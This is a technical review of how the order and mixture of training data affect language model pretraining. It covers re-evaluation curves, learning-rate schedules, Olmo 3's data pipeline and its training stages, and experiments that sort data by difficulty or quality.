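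Now suppose that ηλ starts at 0.001 and falls linearly to zero. Later updates are reduced fewer times, but their steps are also smaller. If u is the fraction of training remaining after an update, the update's weight is roughly 0.001 × u × e^(−2u²), which is largest at u = 0.5, halfway through the run.

| Position of the update | Weight × 1,000, constant rate | Weight × 1,000, rate falling to zero |
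|---|---|---|
| First | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| A quarter of the way | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Halfway | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Three quarters of the way | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Last | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The falling rate spreads the weight much more evenly across batches, which averages out more of the noise in the gradients. It also gives the last few batches almost no weight. The position of the peak depends on how long AdamW's averaging lasts compared with the whole run. Here it lasts about 1/0.001, or 1,000 steps, which is a quarter of the run. With the same settings over 16,000 steps, the peak would move from halfway through the run to three quarters of the way through.

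### The training re-evaluation curve

These weights describe updates, not what the model retains from the text. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, measured retention directly. They ran a finished model over its training batches in their original order, without updating it, and recorded its loss on each batch. They call the result the training re-evaluation curve. Its value at step t is L(Bₜ; θ_T), the loss of the final parameters θ_T on batch Bₜ.

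All the batches are random samples of one mixture, so none is harder on average. If the model retained them all equally, a curve of its performance on each batch, in training order, would be flat. The researchers computed roughly 600 such curves, for models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters, and they weren't flat. The models did about as well on early batches as on text they had never read, and better on batches from a certain stretch later in training.

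In one experiment, the learning rate fell abruptly to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of training. The ordinary training loss, measured on each new batch, then dropped quickly. The re-evaluation curve reached its lowest point before the learning rate fell and rose afterwards, because an update made at a hundredth of the rate has about a hundredth of the weight. Ordinary training loss shows how good the model has become, but it is a poor measure of how much the model retains from the current batch.

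The weights can't explain the whole curve, however. When the learning rate repeatedly rose and fell, so did the weights, but only the later swings showed clearly in the re-evaluation curve. Bergsma and colleagues attribute this to drift. An update improves the model's predictions for a batch given the values of all the other parameters at that moment. Thousands of steps later, those values have changed, so the update, though still part of the weighted average, may no longer help with that batch and may even hurt.

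They work this out for a simple model in which the loss on each batch is a parabola in a single parameter, with its lowest point at the value that suits the batch best. SGD then produces a weighted average of these best values, as in the example with targets 0 and 1. If the best values never moved, the weights alone would determine the curve. If they do move, an early batch can have a large weight and a high loss. For real models, the researchers use the formula

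predicted curve = 1 − c(t)^0.5 × tᵐ

where t is the fraction of training completed, c(t) is the weight at that point, rescaled, and m expresses how much the early updates lose through drift. If m were 3, an update halfway through would keep only an eighth of its effect, and in the example of the rate that falls to zero, the lowest point of the curve would move from halfway to about 87% of the way.

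Bergsma and colleagues used models with 111 million parameters to fit a rule that predicts m from the number of training tokens per parameter and AdamW's averaging time. For models with up to 3.3 billion parameters, the predicted curves had a correlation of about 0.98 with the measured ones. They also compared two models with 3.9 billion parameters and identical training settings, one starting from random values and the other from a trained model. The averaging weights were the same for both, but the curves differed, as the drift term predicted. An engineer can therefore predict which stretch of training will be retained best before training begins, without knowing what the model has learned.

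The curve measures retention, which may differ from influence. An early batch can change the course of training even if the final model does no better on it than on new text. *Straight to Zero* acknowledges that the weighted average leaves out this dependence of later updates on earlier ones. That dependence may explain why Jiachen Wang and co-workers, using their method for tracing the effect of training data, find a period of high influence near the start, where the re-evaluation curve shows almost no retention.

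### Moving the good data

If the final model retains data from some positions in training better than others, the best data should presumably go in those positions. Bergsma and colleagues tested this with models of 610 million parameters, each trained on 45 billion tokens from a general mixture without GitHub code and 5 billion from a mixture with 30% GitHub code. They divided training into ten equal parts and, for each of three learning-rate schedules, trained ten models, each with the code-heavy text in a different part. They then measured the loss of all 30 models on held-out code.

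For all three schedules, the best place for the code was the tenth of training where the re-evaluation curve was lowest. When the learning rate fell linearly to zero, this was the final tenth, which matches the common practice of saving the best data for last. When the learning rate dropped abruptly at 70% of training, the best place was before the drop, and saving the code for last would have put it where the model retained little of it.

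Under each schedule, only the best of the ten placements gave a lower loss on code than uniform mixing, which spreads the same code evenly over the whole run. That placement also worsened predictions of general text the most. Each placement was run only once, so small differences between neighbouring tenths may not mean much.

A larger test used the model with 3.9 billion parameters, which had already trained on about 900 billion tokens. The researchers continued its training for 18 billion tokens and inserted 1.3 billion tokens of maths-heavy text either around the middle or at the end. Placing the text around the middle worked better at all three learning rates they tried. The curve dipped deepest at the highest rate, but even the better placement at that rate left the model worse on new mathematics than before the extra training. The model retained the inserted text well but learned little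 that carried over to new text. The curve can therefore help researchers choose where to place data within a schedule, but it isn't a reliable way to choose between schedules.

Bergsma and colleagues also apply the theory to published models. Meta reported that final training on school mathematics problems greatly helped the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model but had no effect on the 405-billion-parameter one. Their explanation is that the larger model's final phase lasted only 40 million tokens, or about three updates, at a learning rate near zero. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by retraining the larger model with the problems placed earlier.

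### When to use scarce good data

Zhu and colleagues approach the same decision from the other side. They ask which schedule would be best in a model simple enough to solve, where the developer controls both the position of the good data and the batch size. The model is a linear regression, which SGD trains in a single pass at a constant learning rate. Good and bad examples follow the same underlying rule, but the answers in the bad ones contain more random error. Up to constant factors, the expected excess loss, which is the part that perfect knowledge of the rule would remove, is

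t⁻ˢ + η ∫₀ᵗ K(t − u) × σ²(u) / b(u) du, with K(a) = (a + 1)^−(2 − 1/β)

Time t is the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate, σ²(u) is the amount of error in the data used at time u, and b(u) is the batch size. The first term is the part of the rule that training has not yet learned. A small s means the problem is hard and this part shrinks slowly. The second term is the noise that has entered the parameters, and K describes how it fades with age. The number β is greater than one and measures how quickly the features of the problem become less important. If β is 2, noise that entered 99 units of time ago counts a thousandth as much as noise entering now.

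For a fixed schedule of batch sizes, the formula implies that good data should go where K(T − t)/b(t)² is largest, where T is the end of training. The batch size is squared because a large batch already averages out much of the noise and also uses more of the scarce good data in each update. With a constant batch size, only K matters, and the good data should come last, since recent noise has had the least time to fade.

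If the batch size instead grows during training in the way that best suppresses noise, the two effects cancel and every position for the good data is equally good. This remains true when the developer chooses everything together, as long as s is above 1 − 1/β, where noise is the main obstacle. In that case, good data is best used in smaller batches. If it has a tenth of the error variance, a tenth of the batch size gives the same noise per update and ten times as many updates from the same tokens. If s is below 1 − 1/β, the main obstacle is the number of updates. Training should then use the smallest practical batches for most of the run, put the good data last, and enlarge the batches only near the end.

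In simulations that satisfied the assumptions, with 30% good data and a constant batch size, placing the good data late gave the lowest loss, followed by mixing it evenly, placing it in the middle, and placing it early. With the growing batch size, the differences between placements were within the margin of error. These results confirm the mathematics, but they don't test whether a language model behaves like a linear regression.

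The experiments on language models tested the advice about batch sizes. The largest used a mixture-of-experts model, which activates 2.4 billion of its 15 billion parameters for each token. During mid-training on 108 billion tokens, Zhu and colleagues cut the batch size when the better data began, kept it low for a while and then raised it. Average accuracy on 14 tests was 51.5%, compared with 49.8% and 48.5% for two common schedules with constant batches and a falling learning rate. In a separate comparison, cutting the batch size did better than raising it on the mid-training data (49.1% versus 47.7%) but worse on ordinary pre-training data (33.2% versus 33.8%). That fits the prediction that smaller batches help when the data gets cleaner. A constant small batch did worse than either on the mid-training data despite making more updates, so the number of updates can't fully explain the results.

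None of these runs moved the good data to a different position, so only simulations support the claim that placement sometimes makes no difference. The theory also holds the learning rate constant, whereas developers usually lower it just as the best data arrives, a conflict that experiments on sorted data examine directly. Finally, the theory defines good data as teaching the same rule as bad data with fewer errors, but a mathematics textbook also contains material that most web pages lack. In the code experiment, the model needed the special text for its subject matter, which the theory cannot represent because its data differs only in noise.

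## Developers' reports: how the reading order is set in practice

There are theoretical reasons for putting good text in one part of training rather than another, but developers who explain their order mostly give more practical ones, such as how much text of each kind they could find and how much compute long sequences take. Olmo 3 is a good run to follow from start to finish because the Allen Institute for AI published the text and code for every stage.

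### From a web archive to sorted text

Simple rules removed most of the institute's initial 252.6 billion web documents. Ettinger and colleagues count 103 billion documents that were too short or too long, and 57 billion with too many symbols or too few letters. The filter for English came late in the process and removed only 6 billion. All this cost about $11,300 in rented computing, far less than the cost of training.

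Two thirds of the 38.7 billion documents that remained were exact copies of others. After deleting those, the software looked for near-copies, such as one article under two different page headers, and kept the version crawled most recently. It then searched for passages of at least 500 bytes that occurred more than once, such as menus, and deleted the repeats. This last pass removed few whole documents but 14% of the text.

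Two small classifiers sorted the remaining 9.7 billion documents, one into 24 topics and the other into 20 grades of quality within each topic. The developers trained the quality classifier to recognise text that resembles instructions, simple explanations and chatbot conversations, so an accurate train timetable would presumably get a low grade. This sorting put each document in one of 480 bins, and the developers could set how often the model would read from each.

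### Choosing the shares

Academic papers, code, mathematics and encyclopedias brought the pool to 9.31 trillion tokens, from which the developers made a mix of 5.93 trillion. Code was 1.5% of the pool but 6.9% of the mix, because they used it about three times. They used a collection of mathematical web pages about four and a half times, and the general web text an average of about 0.5 times.

Within the web text, the best 5% of pages in a topic could appear up to seven times. In trials with models of 1 billion parameters, this worked better than keeping only the top 50%, 30%, 10% or 5% of pages and treating them all alike. Repetition also affects order, because a model tends to see a copy of a good page late in training even if nobody places it there. If a shuffle scatters seven copies of a page at random, the last copy comes on average seven eighths of the way through training, whereas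 a page with a single copy comes on average halfway.

The developers set the shares of topics and sources using the trials with 30-million-parameter models. They trained about five of these models for each source or topic to be weighed, with proportions drawn at random around those of the pool. For each test, they fitted one equation to predict loss from the proportions. Software then searched for the mixture with the lowest predicted average loss among those that repeated no source more than about four to seven times.

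Researchers call an equation of this kind a mixing law. In the version that Ye and co-workers proposed in *Data Mixing Laws*, the loss on one kind of text, i, is

Lᵢ = cᵢ + kᵢ × exp(tᵢ₁r₁ + tᵢ₂r₂ + … + tᵢₘrₘ)

Here r₁ to rₘ are the shares of the m sources, which add up to one, and c, k and t are numbers that researchers fit to the results of small runs. A negative t means more of that source lowers the loss. Suppose the loss on code is 1 + 1.5 × exp(−3r), where r is the share of code. Raising the share from 10% to 20% lowers the loss from 2.11 to 1.82, and raising it to 30% lowers the loss to 1.61. Each extra tenth lowers the loss by less than the one before and leaves less room for other text.

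The equation has no term for time and treats the shares as constant, so a developer can use it to decide how much code to include but not when to include it. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, note that *Data Mixing Laws* leaves schedules that change over time as a possible extension. The method behind Olmo 3 likewise leaves adjustment during a run to later work.

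People made many of the choices that were fixed inputs to the equations. The Olmo 3 developers optimised the web topics first and froze the result. They then fixed code at a quarter of a trial mixture while they optimised the programming languages, and they added the topics of the academic papers last because those files were ready last. They also chose the tests, and optimising for questions and answers, for mathematics or for code alone produced three different mixtures.

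Those special-purpose mixtures raise doubts about the mixture the developers used. The table below gives the loss for models with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. The loss is in bits per byte, which is the negative log-probability of the correct answer divided by the answer's length.

| Mixture | Questions and answers | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same proportions as the pool | 1.017 | 0.719 | 0.592 |
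| Optimised for questions and answers | 0.972 | 0.643 | 0.535 |
| Optimised for mathematics | 0.979 | 0.586 | 0.497 |
| Optimised for code | 0.986 | 0.619 | 0.481 |
| Optimised for all three | 0.995 | 0.617 | 0.489 |

Every optimised mixture beat the natural proportions. The mathematics mixture also beat the all-round one on two of the three measures and was only slightly worse on code. Ettinger and colleagues attribute the all-round mixture's higher losses to trade-offs between goals, but that doesn't seem enough to explain why the mathematics mixture did better on two measures. The method evidently finds good mixtures, though not necessarily the best one.

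### Cutting, packing and shuffling

*Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's report on its Gopher model, describes how to turn a mixture of documents of very different lengths into training sequences. The software picks a document at random from one source, cuts out a piece of up to 30,720 bytes, tokenises it and marks its beginning and end. It joins ten such pieces, cuts the result into sequences of 2,048 tokens and discards any remainder. It then draws sequences from each source according to the mixture weights, shuffles them and groups them into batches.

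Such software can easily distort what a model reads. For example, if the piece could start anywhere in the document with equal probability, the model would almost never see a document's first token. DeepMind's engineers therefore let the starting point fall before the document begins, in which case the piece starts with the first token.

For the first two stages of Olmo 3, the developers joined whole documents and cut the result at fixed lengths. OLMo-core's *Datasets and Data loading*, the guide to the institute's training code, lists this as the simplest method. The method wastes no space but cuts many documents in two. For the last stage, which focused on long documents, the developers switched to a method that fits documents together so that fewer need cutting. This added a little padding and substantially improved scores on tests with long inputs.

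Packing also determines which text comes before a document. If a recipe precedes a court ruling in the same sequence, the model can use the recipe to predict the opening of the ruling, unless the software prevents it. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 1.9 billion parameters from the Chinese video company Bilibili. The software masked earlier documents and restarted the position count at each document boundary. The Olmo 3 developers also masked earlier documents when they trained on long documents.

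The data is then shuffled. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark for language models, explains that using the same seed is not enough to reproduce someone else's order. The software shuffles sequences, not documents, so a different tokeniser or sequence length produces different sequences to shuffle.

In OLMo-core's *data loader*, shuffling is on by default, and the order depends on a seed that is 0 unless an engineer changes it. NVIDIA's *datasets package*, the documentation for another training program, describes a similar design, in which the software builds a document index, a sequence index and a shuffled index from one random seed.

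An engineer who knows the seed can put a document at an exact point in training. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* tested this in the second stage of an OLMo 2 model's training. The researchers planted 12,414 copies of documents at chosen positions and found every copy where they had planned it. The run stopped and restarted four times, and each time the software restored its place in the list.

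Placing text in the training order doesn't guarantee that it will affect the model, however. The training software ignored the loss on any chunk in which a short string of tokens repeated at least 32 times in a row. This rule applied to 43 of the planted chunks, and two documents that appeared only once had no influence on the model.

### Three stages of one run

The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model trained once on the whole 5.93-trillion-token mix. The 32-billion-parameter model stopped at 5.5 trillion tokens, leaving about 7% of the mix unused. Mid-training then used 100 billion tokens from a separate pool of 2.19 trillion.

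| Kind of text | Share of pre-training | Share of mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 76.1% | 27.5% |
| Academic PDFs | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Code | 6.9% | 20.0% |
| Mathematics, including papers in LaTeX | 3.4% | 19.2% |
| Questions with answers | none | 13.9% |
| Worked reasoning | none | 8.3% |
| Instructions with responses | none | 6.1% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | none as plain articles |

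Ettinger and colleagues give two reasons for holding back the questions, reasoning and instructions. These collections are too small to make much difference among trillions of other tokens, and they raise test scores so much that including them would make other sources hard to compare during development. Neither reason is about the order in which a model learns best. The developers kept some web pages and PDFs in mid-training to avoid too sharp a change in the data.

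The developers chose the mid-training text more by trial and error than by equation. In a typical trial, they continued training an existing model on 5 billion tokens from a candidate source mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text. They gave a second model 10 billion tokens of web text for comparison. They ran 80 trials on 25 mathematical sources and kept five. One source of multiple-choice questions, rewritten from Reddit discussions, raised a general knowledge score from 55.6 to 58.8 but lowered a school mathematics score from 22.4 to 21.2.

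The developers then combined the promising sources in five rounds of full-length tests. They also tried two lopsided mixtures. A model trained without mathematics, code or reasoning data scored 27.5 on mathematics and 78.1 on multiple-choice questions outside science. A model trained with plenty of all three, but no question-and-answer or instruction data, scored 60.8 and 69.6. The model trained on the mixture they chose scored 57.3 and 77.4. Someone who cared mainly about mathematics could reasonably have chosen the second lopsided mixture instead.

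The best proportions also depended on the stage. When the developers reused the pre-training topic weights for the web text in mid-training, the results were no better than with natural proportions, so they dropped the weights.

Some material can come too early. The developers tried mid-training on conversations with the special markers that separate speakers in a chat. The model then printed those markers in its answers, and its score on school mathematics fell from 49 to 0, mostly because the scoring program could no longer find the answer. With ordinary text in place of the markers, the score was 46. The developers left the markers for post-training.

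Olmo 3's developers ran mid-training of the 32-billion-parameter model twice on the same mixture, shuffled differently each time. One run averaged 66.8 on mathematics and the other 65.4, and a model with the average of their parameters scored 69.7. The paper's text gives the averaged model a smaller gain over the second run than the table of scores implies, but the two runs are about 1.4 points apart in both. The three final-stage runs of the smallest model in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* differed by at most one point on the same tests. Two or three runs are too few to estimate the spread reliably, but the shuffle seems to matter far less than the move to mid-training, which brought new text and a new learning-rate schedule and raised the 32-billion-parameter model's mathematics average from 48.4.

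The last stage taught the models to handle sequences of 65,536 tokens, eight times as long as before. It used 50 billion tokens for the smaller model and 100 billion for the larger. About 18% of the text was long academic PDFs, and 16% was long PDFs with generated exercises inserted, such as counting how often a word occurs. The other 66% came from the mid-training mix, because a trial with 66% long documents and 34% mid-training data had lowered scores on ordinary tests by 2.5 points, compared with 0.8 points for the chosen mix.

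Developers do most of the training on short sequences and leave long ones until late because long ones take more compute. Even with two thirds of the text carried over, the larger model's mathematics score dropped from 69.7 to 61.4 in the long-sequence stage, so a later stage can evidently undo some of what an earlier one achieved.

Other developers differ in when they run the long-context stage and how long it lasts. Ettinger and colleagues report that it came before mid-training for Llama 3.1, after mid-training for Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, and only after training on example answers for GLM 4.5. Its length ranged from under 20 billion tokens for Nemotron Nano 2 to 840 billion for DeepSeek V3.1. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a long-context stage that followed three stages of pre-training and drew on the Allen Institute's older mid-training mix, which the institute had assembled for a different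 purpose. This variation suggests that no single arrangement is clearly best.

### Changing the data during a run

Engineers could make all the choices described so far before the relevant stage began, but they have also changed the training text in the middle of a run. Elgaar and Amiri cite Meta's Llama 3, from 2024, as an example. Meta's engineers raised the shares of non-English text and mathematics as training went on, added more recent web pages in the later stages, and cut back on text they had come to rate as poor. No one can tell from a single run how much each change contributed.

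Google's engineers intervened for a different reason when they trained PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, in 2022. The loss sometimes jumped suddenly, so they went back to a version of the model saved about 100 updates before the jump and skipped between 200 and 500 batches. The jump didn't recur. They then trained on the suspect batches from a different saved version, and the loss didn't jump there either, so the jumps came from the combination of particular batches and a particular state of the model.

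PaLM's training is one of the few cases in ordinary pre-training where the model's state affected which text came next. The influence was very limited, because the engineers decided what to skip and the existing shuffle supplied the batches that followed. Returning to an earlier checkpoint doesn't always work, as DeepSeek's engineers found with their V4 models.

Recent reports also describe changes to a run's length or learning rate. The smaller Olmo 3 model followed the first half of a learning-rate curve designed for 5 trillion tokens, and the developers stretched the second half to cover the whole mix. A.X K2's developers cut their first stage short. Motif 3's mixture shifted on a schedule, so it doesn't count as a change of this kind.

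Engineers need to know how good the model is to react sensibly, but a high learning rate makes this hard to measure. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, they could lower the rate to zero at intervals and test the result. That took too much compute for the larger model, so they averaged the parameters from four points 1,000 updates apart and tested the average.

### Better text in the last tenth

Li and colleagues at Bilibili ran one of the few published tests of whether using more good text late in training helps under different learning-rate schedules. They compared a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate along a smooth curve over the whole run, with a warmup–stable–decay schedule, which keeps the rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only at the end, here in the last 10%. They trained with each schedule twice, once with the usual mixture throughout and once with a larger share of curated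 text, such as books and academic papers, in the last 10%.

Extra curated text raised the average over six tests to 38.10, the best result, when used with the constant-then-falling schedule, but slightly lowered the average with the cosine schedule.

Li and colleagues suggest that the model needs time to adapt to the new mixture and that the cosine schedule leaves too low a learning rate for this. That is plausible, because updates at a very low rate contribute little to the final model. In the schedules they illustrate, the rate falls to a tenth of its peak. When the curated text arrives at 90% of training, the cosine schedule is already down to about 12% of the peak, while the other schedule is still at its peak.

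Olmo 3 avoided this problem by raising the learning rate again for mid-training. Pre-training of the larger model ended at a rate of 0.000062. Mid-training began at 0.000207, more than three times as high, and the rate then fell to zero.

The Bilibili test offers only limited evidence. Li and colleagues don't give the size of the models in this experiment or mention repeat runs, and a small loss under the cosine schedule could be due to chance. The runs that ended with curated text also seem to have included more of it in total, since nothing indicates that the developers used less of it earlier. The comparison therefore tests the effect of adding good text late in training, but not whether the same text would have helped more earlier.

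For the finished model, the developers used the better combination on a larger scale. They trained on 2.8 trillion tokens, lowering the learning rate and raising the share of curated text over the last 400 billion. They describe the increase in curated text as substantial but give no figure.

They also measured the effect of including 7% instruction data in this final phase by comparing two runs started from the same saved model. With the instruction data, a general knowledge score rose from 43.8 to 51.2 and a school mathematics score from 12.8 to 28.9, while an everyday reasoning score fell from 63.2 to 57.8. A developer who adds instructions near the end and also changes the order could easily credit the order with gains that came from the instructions.

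### What developers publish

Few developers publish enough for anyone else to reconstruct what data their model was trained on and when. Li and colleagues list 25 open models and versions, mostly from 2023 and 2024, and mark six as having a fully public corpus. Only two of the six, OLMo and Amber, also disclose the training process, they note. Olmo 3 also publishes its mixes, code and many saved versions of the model, but the mixes are reconstructions of what the software sampled during training.

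More often, developers release the finished parameters with a report that outlines the training. The *DeepSeek-V4* report gives the number of tokens, the learning rates and how the batch size grew. *Solar Open Technical Report* describes a move from noisy to curated text. Such details show how long a stage lasted or roughly what it contained, but not the order of the documents. Ettinger and colleagues complain that the open-weight models used in most research on reinforcement learning are released without their pre-training or mid-training data.

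Developers of closed models can disclose even less. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of how the company built the dataset or trained the model, citing competition and safety. Outsiders had no basis for judging whether the order of the training data affected the model's abilities.

Even reports that describe an order are weak evidence in its favor, because developers seldom test the alternatives. The trials behind Olmo 3's mid-training compare mixtures at the same point in training, so they can't show whether spreading the reasoning examples over the whole run would have worked better or worse. Ettinger and colleagues also developed the recipe on models with at most 7 billion parameters, then quickly applied it to the larger model.

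The results may not carry over to another model, either. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model built partly for completing code, describes an attempt to reproduce the benefit of Olmo 3's long-document mix. The developers kept the model, the optimiser and the number of updates the same and added the Olmo 3 text to their own. Scores on a long-input test fell by 2 to 3 points at every length. Most of the mixtures they tried gave very similar results. This suggests that the benefit depends on what else the model was trained on, but it doesn't refute the original finding, because their model and basic mixture differed from the Allen Institute's.

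Even a sharp improvement right after a change can be a coincidence. While Bilibili's 1.9-billion-parameter model trained with a constant learning rate and an unchanged mixture, its scores on two knowledge tests stayed around 26 and 27 for the first trillion tokens, then rose to about 33 and 36 over the next 200 billion. Li and colleagues can't explain the rise. If they had switched to better text at one trillion tokens, the switch would have seemed to cause it.

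## Controlled experiments: sorting data by difficulty or quality

To measure the effect of order alone, researchers train the same model twice on the same text, once shuffled and once sorted. They sort the text by a score that a program gives each piece, perhaps for how unusual its words are or how much it resembles a good explanation. They keep the model's design, the number of tokens and the training settings the same, so any difference between the two finished models must come from the order or from chance.

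Elgaar and Amiri followed this design strictly. They cut The Pile, a public collection of web pages, papers, code and other text, into samples of 2,048 tokens and used the same samples in every run. They point out that their experiments still can't show that difficulty caused the difference.

### What else sorting changes

One of their orders sorted samples by how common the words in them are in everyday English, with the rarest first. Code contains few ordinary words, so text from GitHub and Stack Exchange, two sites that programmers use, came early. Abstracts of medical papers came around the middle, and general web pages came late. In the shuffled run, the mix of sources hardly changed during training. If the two models differ, the reason may be word frequency or training on code before web pages. Sorting separately within each source would help distinguish these explanations.

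This order runs roughly from easy to hard for a language model, because the models' loss was low on code and high on web pages, though few people would describe it that way.

A curriculum can also act as a filter, because the last samples in a sorted run are often junk. In the frequency order, they included the letter A repeated over and over. A sorted run may therefore score best before it ends. If researchers report that score, they are comparing a model that never trained on the worst text with a shuffled model that trained on some of it from the start.

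The choice of test can favour one order. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, measured the loss on high-quality held-out web text. A model that has just been trained on similar text has an advantage on such a test. When they kept the learning rate constant and put the best text first, the loss rose during training, probably because the batches became less and less similar to the test text.

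### Starting with easy text

In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 models to test ordering the training data from easy to hard. Most of the models had 500 million parameters and were trained on 10 billion tokens of English web text. The researchers scored the text in six ways: how far a compression program could shrink it, its number of tokens per word, its score on a standard readability formula, the variety of its vocabulary, its length, and its perplexity under a separate language model. Scoring 10 billion tokens by any one measure took less than half an hour on a rented machine and cost under two dollars.

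In the strictest experiment, researchers sorted the same 10 billion tokens by each of six scores. With five of them, the sorted runs led the shuffled run on the average of eight tests for about the first 4 billion tokens, and then most of the lead disappeared. Sorting by vocabulary, with the least varied text first, did best. That model's highest test result was 1.8% above the shuffled run's, and it took 17.9% fewer updates. Sorting by perplexity worked well at first but less well towards the end, where the text was often noisy as well as hard.

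The exception was the run sorted by the readability formula, which started behind and caught up steadily. A high score on this formula means easy text. If the researchers sorted by the raw score from low to high, this run went from hard to easy, which might explain its slow start.

Other experiments in the same paper changed the data as well as the order. Zhang and colleagues divided a larger pool into ten groups by difficulty and drew from each in turn. Under one of their sampling rules, about a quarter of the tokens came from the hardest group and less than 1% from the easiest, whereas a shuffled run draws about equally from all ten. When they drew equal amounts from every group, a run grouped by compression score took 39.5% fewer updates to match the shuffled run's best result. It took 41.7% fewer when it went through all ten groups ten times.

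They summarise the savings as 18% to 45%, but the 45% figure comes from a run that reached only 99.5% of the shuffled run's best score. The largest saving they report for a run that fully matched that score is 41.7%.

To test whether the gain came from leaving out the hardest text, the researchers took three runs that had peaked early, shuffled the text each had read up to its peak, and trained new models on it. The new models beat the ordinary shuffled run but did worse than the sorted runs on the same text. In these three cases, leaving out the hardest text therefore explains part of the gain, and the order of the text explains the rest. The check doesn't rule out that the order helped because the mix of web pages changed during training.

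The gains also lasted into later training. The researchers continued training several models on 10 billion new shuffled tokens. The model that had started with the vocabulary order finished this phase up to 3.5% ahead of one trained only on shuffled text. The 3.5% lead came from continuing the model's best saved version, which had not been trained on the last part of the sorted text. Continuing from the final version, which had been trained on all of it, gave a lead of 2.6%, the fairer measure of the effect of order. A model with 3 billion parameters gained 2.0% from the same treatment over 40 billion tokens, and the small model's lead was still about 3.1% after 100 billion.

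But the tests were hard for models of this size. One model with 500 million parameters scored 19% on a set of science questions, most with four choices, and 49% on a language test with two choices. Neither score is better than guessing, so the average depends on the few tests where such models can beat chance. When Zhang and colleagues repeated six of the best settings twice more, the gains remained, so luck alone probably doesn't explain them.

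### What is left after 300 billion tokens

Elgaar and Amiri trained for thirty times as long. They tested four orders on models with 14 to 410 million parameters and two on a model with 1 billion. Each run of the 1-billion-parameter model took 5,700 hours on a single A100 processor. Besides word frequency, they sorted by the age at which people usually learn a sample's words and by the variety of its verbs. The verb score is the number of different verbs divided by the square root of the total number of verbs, so a sample with 100 verbs, 40 of them different, scores 4.

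After 10 to 60 billion tokens, models trained on the different orders looked much alike. Later, the smaller models trained on shuffled text started to get worse. Their last layer is too narrow to represent all the predictions they have to make, and late in training it came to depend on a few dominant directions. This happened in models with up to 160 million parameters when the data was shuffled, and much less when it was sorted.

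Shuffled runs also tended to have noisier gradients in models with up to 70 million parameters. Elgaar and Amiri measure this with the gradient noise scale, the variance of the batch gradients divided by the squared length of their average. The differences had mostly disappeared by 410 million parameters, and the two runs at 1 billion fitted the same trend.

They also looked at whether sorting changes the stages of learning a model goes through. They calculated 14 statistics of the parameters of every saved version, then used a statistical model to assign each version to one of five phases. The smallest models went through the same sequence of phases in all four orders, but spent different amounts of time in each phase. This suggests that the orders changed what the models read during each phase more than they changed the phases. Since the method fits a single set of five phases to all the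 runs, it would probably miss subtler differences.

Some skills depended strongly on the order. In a set of grammar tests, the verb order raised accuracy on one kind of question by about 9 points on average across the five model sizes, but slightly lowered it at 410 million parameters. The frequency order lowered accuracy on sentences with phrases such as "at least" by about 14 points on average, but at 410 million parameters accuracy was 3.5 points higher than with shuffling. These results are too irregular to show that any of these orders is better in general.

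Running a curriculum backwards tests whether its direction matters or any sorted order would do. Elgaar and Amiri tried this with the verb order on a 31-million-parameter model. The backward run was less accurate than the forward run for most of training and had lost the forward run's advantage by the end, though its last layer still did better than the shuffled run's. Direction evidently matters for accuracy at this size, but reversing the verb scores also reverses the order of the sources, so we can't tell which of the two was responsible.

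### Saving the best text for last

Sorting by quality instead of difficulty puts the best text at the end of training, when developers have usually lowered the learning rate. Bergsma and colleagues compared schedules on shuffled text and found that lowering the rate linearly to zero worked best. A 610-million-parameter model trained this way on 80 tokens per parameter had a lower loss than one trained on 200 with a rate that fell only to a tenth of its peak. But as the rate approaches zero, the last batches have very little effect on the model, even if they contain the best text.

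Luo and colleagues tested this conflict by training models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens of web text. They sorted the text by how closely it resembled example instructions and popular answers on a Reddit forum for simple explanations. At a constant learning rate, ending with the best text gave a clearly lower loss than shuffling. This advantage shrank when the learning rate fell at the end of the run, and shrank further when it fell for longer or to a lower value.

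Luo and colleagues also looked for a way to reduce noise other than lowering the learning rate. They kept the rate constant and averaged the parameters of the last six saved versions of the model. In the one-parameter example, the parameter swings between one third and two thirds. The average of those two values is 0.5, the best possible value, even though every step was large.

They compared three kinds of average. The simplest gives each of the six versions equal weight. The second, an exponential average, starts from the oldest version and mixes in each later one with a weight of 0.2, so by the paper's formula the newest gets 20% of the total weight and the oldest about 33%. The third sets the weights to imitate a falling learning rate. On sorted text, the first two gave average test scores of 50.94 and 50.95, and the third gave 50.68. The table uses the exponential average.

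| Learning rate | Shuffled | Best text last |
|---|---|---|
| Falling throughout (cosine) | 49.13 | 49.73 |
| Constant, then falling at the end | 50.56 | 50.34 |
| Constant, with averaging | 49.94 | 50.95 |

The test scores fit this explanation less well than the losses do. Sorting raised scores by 0.6 points with the cosine schedule, which should have wasted the most good text, and lowered them by 0.2 points with the schedule that reduced the learning rate only at the end. The best sorted run beat the best shuffled run by only 0.4 points.

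Luo and colleagues got still better results from a compromise, in which they let the learning rate fall only to about a third of its peak and also averaged the saved versions. Compared with shuffled text and the usual steep decay, the combination of sorting, milder decay and averaging gained 1.64 points (1.68 in their detailed results). Not all of that gain comes from the order. When both runs used averaging and a constant learning rate, sorting alone added about one point. It added about as much in a second experiment, which trained on ordinary web text and then on a smaller amount of better text.

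In the second experiment, sorting only the better text in the final phase didn't help, but sorting each phase separately helped as much as sorting everything together, so the order of the ordinary text must have mattered too. Luo and colleagues suggest that the model forgets the worst of that text if it comes early enough.

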